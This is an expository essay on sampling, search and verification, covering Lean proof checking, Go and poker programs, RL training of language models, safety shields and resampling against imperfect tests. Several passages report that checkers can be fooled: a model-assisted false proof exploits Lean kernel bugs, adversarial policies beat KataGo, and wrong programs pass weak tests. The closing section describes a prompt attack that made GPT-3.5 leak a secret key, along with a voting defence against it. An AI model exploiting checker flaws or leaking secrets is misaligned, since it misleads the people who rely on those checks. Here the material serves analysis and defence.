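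When the checker is sound, the only drawback of a wider search may be the computing it needs, which can be large. More computing helped AlphaProof, but with diminishing returns. On 258 past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours, which is 360 times as much computing. For the hardest problems, the system also trained itself on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. That raised the rate to 53.9% with 50 chip-days per problem and 58.3% with 500.

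### A proof accepted before anyone understood it

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is, roughly, that even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard to find. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof along with the paper.

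Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". A proof checker let mathematicians accept the result first and work on understanding it afterwards. Otherwise, they might have needed months to decide whether to believe it.

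OpenAI said that most of the results in the release came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so the release's success should not be credited to drawing thousands of samples. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A strong model needs fewer attempts per problem, but the checker is just as valuable because a reader can't tell whether an unfamiliar-looking proof is correct.

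Many of the results lacked that protection, since only about 45% of the 722 papers had any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Although a sign error is the kind of mistake a kernel catches, this is weak evidence for the value of checking, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

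AlphaProof builds its proofs inside Lean, whereas OpenAI released written papers with formal versions of many of the proofs. A formal version can differ from the paper it accompanies, so checking it doesn't necessarily verify the proof in the paper.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended.

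Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberate example from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal zero. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the pair 3 and 3 meets the new requirement for every even target from 6 upward. All six kernel checks were correct to accept the proof, because the statement as written is true. The pair added up to the target for only one of the 999,998 targets tested.

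People also make such mistakes. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, because some of its statements were false and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. Contradictory assumptions are particularly bad for a wide search because anything can be proved from them, so a model can "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

Translation into Lean is hard for both models and experts. AlphaProof's translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems at the first attempt. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts failed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems in their first day.

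The most prominent dispute is over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can "blow up", or become infinite. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company put its results fully into Lean. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts.

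Their objection is to the written argument, not the theorem. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the Lean proof establishes it even if the paper argues differently or contains a mistake. The general result isn't a reason for despair either, because it covers every possible text, while a mathematician only has to understand the statement at hand. But someone who wants to reuse the paper's method can't rely on the Lean check to show that the method works.

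The best safeguard is to have people read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which takes far less work than reading the proof. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read the whole proof, and this safeguard doesn't require it. For an earlier OpenAI release, a file listed the names, locations and axioms of the main results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this left readers with twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

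A team running its own searches can go further and finalize the statement before the search begins. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, reviewers examine each new problem, which should preferably need no more than about a page of new definitions. A tool called Comparator then verifies submitted solutions automatically. Testing the statement on small cases is another easy precaution. Trying the number 20 immediately exposed the false Goldbach statement.

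### Bugs in the checker

A wide search may find bugs in the proof checker itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of data-type definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

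A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, even though a different programmer had written it in a different language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed, but the version used was a week old. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel, in its text-handling code, that made a meaningless short proof appear with the check marks of a valid one. Anthropic's real formal proof of the theorem takes 13 million lines. The bug is now fixed, but it is a good reason not to trust what the editor shows on screen.

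The danger from a rare bug in the checker depends on how rare real proofs are. Suppose one sample in a million exploits a bug. If one in 1,000 is a real proof, only about 0.1% of the accepted proofs are false. If the theorem is false, there are no real proofs, so any accepted proof must exploit a bug. An accepted proof therefore deserves the most suspicion when it contradicts what mathematicians expect, or when it follows a very long run of failures.

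Lean's developers have since made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a finished proof and checks it again with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter mode also runs four other kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof, written by Claude under close human supervision, that it never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler used to build con-leche. Con-leche has also been translated into Rust, another programming language, and the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

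The extra checks take little time. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, so there is little excuse for skipping them after a search that took days. Even so, Xena reported in November that in many cases, including OpenAI's October release, nobody had systematically done the tests needed to interpret AI-written Lean code.

### Properties nobody specified

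A proof can be correct and prove exactly the intended statement without giving people what they hoped for. One of OpenAI's results is a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in less than $n \log n$ time, a barrier since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as $n \log^{0.9999999999999} n$, though the number of 9's is approximate. With that exponent, the saving for a billion data points is less than one part in a trillion. Theorists care about breaking the barrier, but an engineer who asked only for "a faster algorithm" would get a valid proof without a useful speedup.

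Another result in the same release shows that every operation on a quantum computer has some helper function that makes it efficient, but the result doesn't give an efficient way to construct that function.

Wide sampling makes such gaps more likely to matter, because the search stops at the first output that meets the stated conditions, even if that output is otherwise of little use. If the missing property is easy to formalise, such as a limit on running time for realistic inputs, the operator can add it to the statement and search again. Clarity and usefulness are much harder to formalise, so the operator can instead collect several accepted proofs and let a person choose among them.

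## Exploring in games and in training

AlphaProof's way of searching for proofs comes from programs that Google DeepMind first built for the board game Go. Those programs explore in practice games by choosing many moves partly at random to find out where they lead, but in serious games they play the best move they have found.

### How AlphaGo Zero searches

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who is winning. The program uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeating three steps:

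1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network estimates who is winning there and gives each possible next move a probability.
3. The program passes the estimate back along the path. For each move on it, the program updates the average value and the visit count, which is the number of times it has tried the move.

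It repeats this 1,600 times for each move it plays, which takes about 0.4 seconds. In the first step, the most promising move $a$ is the one with the highest total of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is its visit count, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves the program has hardly tried, and shrinks each time it tries them.

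Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has made 100 visits in all. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62. Move B has a lower average value of 0.45 and a probability of 0.1, but only three visits. Its total is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, so the program tries B next. If two more visits leave B's average value at 0.45, its total drops just below A's, and the search returns to A.

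The search could still miss a move if the network gives it almost no probability, because $P$ multiplies the whole exploration term. In practice games, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree, which is the position where it has to move. The new probability is 75% of the network's figure plus 25% of a random one. The random figures come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With AlphaGo Zero's settings, roughly a dozen randomly chosen moves get most of the noise. A move with a probability of 0.01% that gets a tenth of the noise rises to about 2.5%, enough for the search to try it. The search can still reject the move if it turns out badly.

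The program then chooses a move according to the visit counts:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

This is the same temperature formula used for tokens, with $\tau$ as the temperature and the logarithm of the visit count as the raw score. For the first 30 moves of a practice game, the temperature is 1. If three moves have 1,200, 300 and 100 visits, the program plays them 75%, 19% and 6% of the time, so its games open in many different ways. After move 30, and throughout serious games, the temperature is close to zero and the program always plays the most-visited move.

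Choosing the most-visited move is safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, because a move with only two visits can have a high average by luck. The search keeps returning to a move only if it still looks good after many tries.

AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess and shogi, uses much the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it chose moves in proportion to visits in training and always took the most-visited move in evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, AlphaZero did once use randomness in serious play, slightly varying its opening moves against opponents that always opened the same way. This avoided duplicate games, but AlphaZero lost more of them.

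### Why a lost practice game does no harm

A Go program has the exact rules built in, so it can work out the position after any sequence of moves. The rules also determine who won. A terrible move in a practice game uses only a fraction of a second of computing, and the network learns from the loss that the move was bad. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard corner openings and came to favor some that were new to human players.

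The exact result also provides a check on the network's estimates. To save computing, AlphaGo Zero resigned practice games that looked lost. In 10% of games, the developers turned resignation off and let the program play to the end, so they could measure what share of the "lost" games it would have won. They set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%.

However, the rules are a sound checker only for finished games. During the search, the program rarely reaches the end of a game, so it has to rely on the network's estimate of who is winning.

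### When predictability is the danger

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so there is a best strategy that always plays the same move in the same position. This is no longer true when players hide information from each other or move at the same time, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Count a win as 1 point and a loss as −1, and suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The opponent's average score is then:

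- $s - p$ for playing rock
- $r - s$ for playing paper
- $p - r$ for playing scissors

The three scores add up to zero, so either all of them are zero or at least one is positive. If one is positive, the opponent can gain on average by always playing that option. All three are zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$, so choosing at random with equal odds is the only strategy that nobody can exploit. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

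In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper, and a player who always chooses rock loses every game to that opponent. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, avoids these average losses, but it also wins nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

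A mixed strategy chooses among several actions at random, and poker players need one to bluff. Suppose the pot holds one chip and a player bets another. The opponent can fold, or call by paying one chip for the chance to win two. If a fraction $b$ of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns $2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1$ chips on average. The opponent should always fold if fewer than a third of the bets are bluffs, and always call if more than a third are. At exactly a third, folding and calling earn the opponent the same amount on average.

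*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that learned such mixtures by playing against copies of itself. After a practice hand, the program works out how much better each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to that action's running total, called regret. In later hands it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regret, so it more often tries those that would have done better in earlier hands. During a real game, Pluribus first works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards. It then draws an action at random from the mixture for the hand it actually has.

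Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five human professionals at a time and won about five big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Luck alone would produce a result that good about 3% of the time. The evidence for its skill is mostly experimental, because an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average against one opponent, but not against five.

AlphaGo Zero uses randomness to learn in practice games of Go and drops it in serious games. In poker, randomness is part of the best strategy, so Pluribus must keep it even when playing for real money. It chooses randomly only among actions it has already rated as worth playing.

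### Beating KataGo with bad moves

Search can't correct an estimate that is wrong in every position searched. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, a program far stronger than human players and the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to the network's evaluation of any position, but not to the numbers inside the network.

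The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. A hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely. A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength.

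The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which itself beats amateurs. One member of the team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

During most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move. The AlphaZero paper argues that tree search works well with a neural network because it averages over many estimates, so their errors tend to cancel out. But errors cancel only if they differ, so if the network misjudges every position that contains such a ring, averaging more estimates gives the same wrong answer.

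KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, gives a further result for the December 2023 network. The table shows ring attackers retrained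 against each defence:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

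The May 2024 network isn't necessarily weaker than the December 2023 one, since a different attacker achieved the higher win rate. But a program that loses about half its games to a player amateurs can beat is not robust. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder, and each defended program beat nearly every attack it had trained on. The remaining problem is that rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how the surrounding stones connect. People see at once that these are the same trick, but KataGo's network does not generalize in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore positions that both would avoid. The noise at the root adds variety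 around good play, far from the attacker's bizarre moves. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

The weakness probably remains. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by playing as chaotically as a hopeless beginner, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is an expert's remark, not a test of the newest networks. According to KataGo's training site, the release of July 29, 2026 added stronger transformer networks, and the main training run was due to switch to them. The 78% in the table gives reason to doubt that this change alone will fix the problem.

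### Why training a language model needs varied samples

Developers use a method much like self-play to train language models to reason. The model draws several samples for each problem, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then makes the tokens in right samples more likely and those in wrong samples less likely. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

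One common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives sample $i$ a score that depends on how it did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of 16 samples are right, each right one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This would happen on every problem if the model always gave the same answer.

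For a problem the model solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 16 samples, the model is nearly certain to produce at least one correct answer if it solves the problem half the time, but has only a 15% chance if it solves it 1% of the time. With 64 samples, that chance rises to 47%. The model can learn the most from hard problems, but it also needs the most samples to learn anything from them.

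### How variety collapses

Training tends to use up the variety it depends on. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and goes wrong the other 30%. Both methods are correct, so the average reward is 0.7. The training adjusts the raw score behind each option in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Method A's raw score therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 units and method B's by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, while the wrong option's falls by 0.21. Method A gains six times as much as method B although it is no more correct. Over many updates the model comes to rely on method A, and if a later problem needs method B, the model may never try it.

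Researchers call the result entropy collapse, because the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities falls toward zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs without any remedy, performance $R$ followed the entropy $H$ closely:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. In effect, the model gains accuracy by losing variety, and once the entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above $b - a$. This is a fit to experiments, so it describes training runs like the ones tested and doesn't prove that every run must stop at that limit.

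The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature during training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a temperature of 1 kept entropy up for longer than a temperature of 0.6 did and gave better results. But a higher temperature can't do much for a model whose entropy has already collapsed, because a token with almost no probability stays rare at any moderate temperature.

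Another remedy loosens the limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. Many methods clip the update, so that training stops raising the probability once it has grown by 20%. A token at 90% can therefore rise all the way to 100%, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. The limit is meant to keep training stable, but it holds back the rare tokens that exploration needs. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit on increases to 28% and left the limit on decreases at 20%.

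They added their changes one at a time, and the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 30% to 50%. Raising the limit contributed two points. The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing groups in which all the samples were right or all were wrong. These figures may depend on the order of the changes, but they suggest that choosing problems of the right difficulty matters at least as much as protecting rare tokens.

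Developers can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities, but the right size is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that a small bonus did almost nothing, while a large one made entropy grow out of control. A model can earn the bonus by giving probability to absurd tokens as easily as to the start of a second method of proof. The researchers got better results by limiting updates only for the small share of tokens that caused most of the collapse in entropy.

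### Does training widen coverage or only sharpen it?

If training mostly makes a model repeat the methods it already uses most, it could make a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the model might solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Low temperature had a similar effect in the earlier example of an easier and a harder problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them at between tens and hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability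 to the solutions the trained models found. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen its coverage.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right final answer through faulty reasoning. They counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on two recent mathematics contests at every sample count up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues also tested programming problems, where the Pythia results suggested that guessing is a much poorer explanation for coverage.

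Other researchers replied that the training may not have gone on long enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep up its entropy. The trained model almost always solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved. Coverage did shrink on some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, as Yue and colleagues would expect. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found both effects, but in its tests, more problems became unsolvable for the models after training than became solvable.

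*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen before. Reinforcement learning widened coverage when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do, but added little when they were familiar or far too hard.

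The evidence suggests that training sharpens by default and can widen coverage when the problems are new and the model's answers stay varied during the run. Most of this evidence comes from small open models and fairly short runs, so it may not apply to the largest models of 2026. OpenAI's October proofs show that a trained model can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but without a comparison with the base model, it is unclear how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

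An operator with a sound checker and a large sampling budget should therefore compare models at the number of samples they plan to draw. The model that does best with one attempt may not do best with 500. If nothing checks the output, sharpening is mostly an advantage.

### Exploring where mistakes are real

A robot that tries a bad move can break itself or injure someone, whereas a failed proof or a lost game of Go does no damage. Even if it takes a random action only 1% of the time, a robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 360 random actions an hour.

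Developers often let robots explore in a simulator first, where crashes do no damage. Unlike a Go program, which can apply the game's rules exactly, a simulator only approximates the physical world. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a gait that never failed in a million practice runs may fail immediately.

Shielding lets a system explore in the real environment but blocks unsafe actions before it takes them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) set out the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Someone first writes the safety rules in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can respond. A program then works out which states are safe:

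1. It starts with every state that breaks no rule.
2. It removes any state from which every available action could lead outside the set if the environment responds in the worst possible way.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

As long as the model of the environment is right, every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the learner inside the set. The shield allows only such actions. It can give the learner a list of them before each choice, or let the learner choose first and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

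The repeated removal matters because an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable later. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a hot-water tank whose valve must stay in position for a few seconds after each change. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve can raise the level by up to two litres per second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule in the first second, when the level reaches 97 at most. By the third second the level may have reached 101, and the controller can't prevent this once the valve is open. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres.

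The learner can choose with any amount of randomness among the actions a shield allows, because a poor choice wastes time or hot water but can't flood the building. A Go program has the same freedom in practice games, but the shield's protection depends on the model of the environment as well as the rules. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations, where the model can match the environment. If a real valve sticks open for five seconds when the model allows for three, the shield will permit an action that overflows the tank. Designers can leave a margin for such errors, but the margin will also block some safe actions.

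Shields are also hard to build for tasks whose dangers nobody can write down in advance. It is easy to formalise "never exceed 100 litres" but not "never upset a customer". For a software agent, a shield can still enforce narrower rules, such as never deleting a table that has no backup or never emailing anyone outside the company. These rules leave out many possible harms, but the agent can't break them, whatever it samples, provided that every action passes through the shield.

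## Resampling until an imperfect test passes

Software tests and AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers, which Lean's kernel and the rules of Go almost never do. An operator can draw samples until one passes, but each draw adds another chance that a wrong answer will be accepted.

### The chance of submitting a right answer

Suppose the operator draws up to $N$ samples and submits the first one that passes. Let $a$ be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. The operator submits sample $j$, and it is right, only if the checker rejects the $j-1$ samples before it and then accepts a right one. This has probability $(1-s)^{j-1}a$. Adding up the cases from 1 to $N$ gives

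$$\text{chance of submitting a right answer} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the operator draws all $N$ samples and picks one at random from those that pass. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The chance of success therefore cannot exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted samples that are right.

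If a model is right 10% of the time and a test accepts 95% of right samples and 5% of wrong ones, then $a$ is 0.095 and $s$ is 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14.

| Samples allowed | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 11.7% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| No limit | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

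Extra samples turn failed searches into submitted answers, always at a rate of about two right ones for each wrong one.

False rejections also lower the ceiling, because the next draw may be a false acceptance. If the test rejected half of the correct samples, the ceiling would fall from 68% to 53%.

A strict checker can also do harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar examined an AI checker for patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that the checker rated above 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best plan under Iyengar's method was therefore to use no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. If a wrong patch can break a working system, the strict threshold may be worth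 using even with one attempt.

A very low false acceptance rate makes little difference in a short search. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate of a search of $N$ samples by at most $N$ times the false acceptance rate. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, the success rate of a 100-sample search drops by at most one percentage point.

False acceptances compound when an agent builds on its own results. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses agents that retry each step of a job until a check passes. If 32% of accepted steps are wrong, as in the example, the chance that five accepted steps in a row are all correct is 14%.

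### Why the best number of attempts is finite

Now suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and submitting nothing is worth 0. With $b = s - a$ for the chance that a sample is wrong but accepted, the expected value of a search is

$$\frac{a - cb}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets always grows with $N$, so only the sign of $a - cb$ matters. In the example, $a$ is about 2.1 times $b$, so if the penalty $c$ for a wrong answer is below about 2.1, every extra sample adds value and the operator should never stop sampling. Above that, each sample loses value, and the operator shouldn't sample at all. Charging for computing doesn't change this, because each new draw has the same chances of passing with a right or wrong answer as the last.

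This all-or-nothing result assumes that all tasks are equally hard. When they aren't, each rejection is evidence that the task is a hard one, on which a sample that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model gets 87% of its samples right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% right on hard ones. The test accepts every right sample and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, their model implies these numbers:

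| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of those that are easy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 58% | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 17% | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 3% | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | 0.5% | 16 | 25 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should stop after two attempts, because a third attempt accepts more wrong answers than right ones. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, the operator shouldn't use this model with this test.

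### False acceptances in real code and mathematics

Stroebl and colleagues also tested this on real programs. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the imperfect checker, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were correct. They used at least 200 samples per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One incorrect function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

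Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. As a result, many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

The researchers then set the penalty for a wrong program at zero to eight times the benefit of a right one. At four times, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. Across the experiments, it was often below ten, and it fell to zero when the penalty was high enough. When the penalty was low, the best number varied widely, because false acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. The models are old and the problems are short, so an operator today should use the method to find a new limit rather than adopt the limit of five.

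Iyengar repeated part of the analysis and found what looks like the opposite. On HumanEval+, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, increases in this rate closely tracked increases in the models' accuracy.

The two results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measured what share of accepted programs were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured what share of wrong programs the tests accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and every right program passes. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to pass the tests, probably because its wrong programs are nearly right.

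An operator who upgrades the model therefore can't reuse the old false acceptance rate. Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each model removed the effect for checkers that give a score, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset.

Answers that pass only after many attempts deserve extra suspicion. In mathematics, many false acceptances are lucky guesses. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took for an answer to pass an automatic check, and had human experts review a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the sampled answers false on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight.

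Two AI judges found the same trend but missed many of the false answers. In the hardest group, they judged only 13% and 24% of the answers false, compared with 49% for the human experts.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports less consistent results from a smaller sample. It tested two small models on 72 programming tasks and retried any program that failed the public tests. For Ornith, 17 of the 54 programs that passed the public tests on the first attempt failed the final tests (31%), compared with 8 of the 15 that passed only on a retry (53%). For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 (18%) and 2 of 13 (15%), so programs that passed on a retry failed no more often.

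### Asking several checkers

If one checker makes mistakes, one remedy is to ask several and take a vote. Watts and Sokol (2024) tested this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using a customer service bot with a secret access key. One attack prompt made GPT-3.5 reveal something about the key in 11 of 50 replies. They then had six copies of a similar model check each reply, and generated a new reply whenever at least four disapproved. Of the next 1,000 accepted replies, 32 leaked the key, so the failure rate fell from about 22% to 3.2%.

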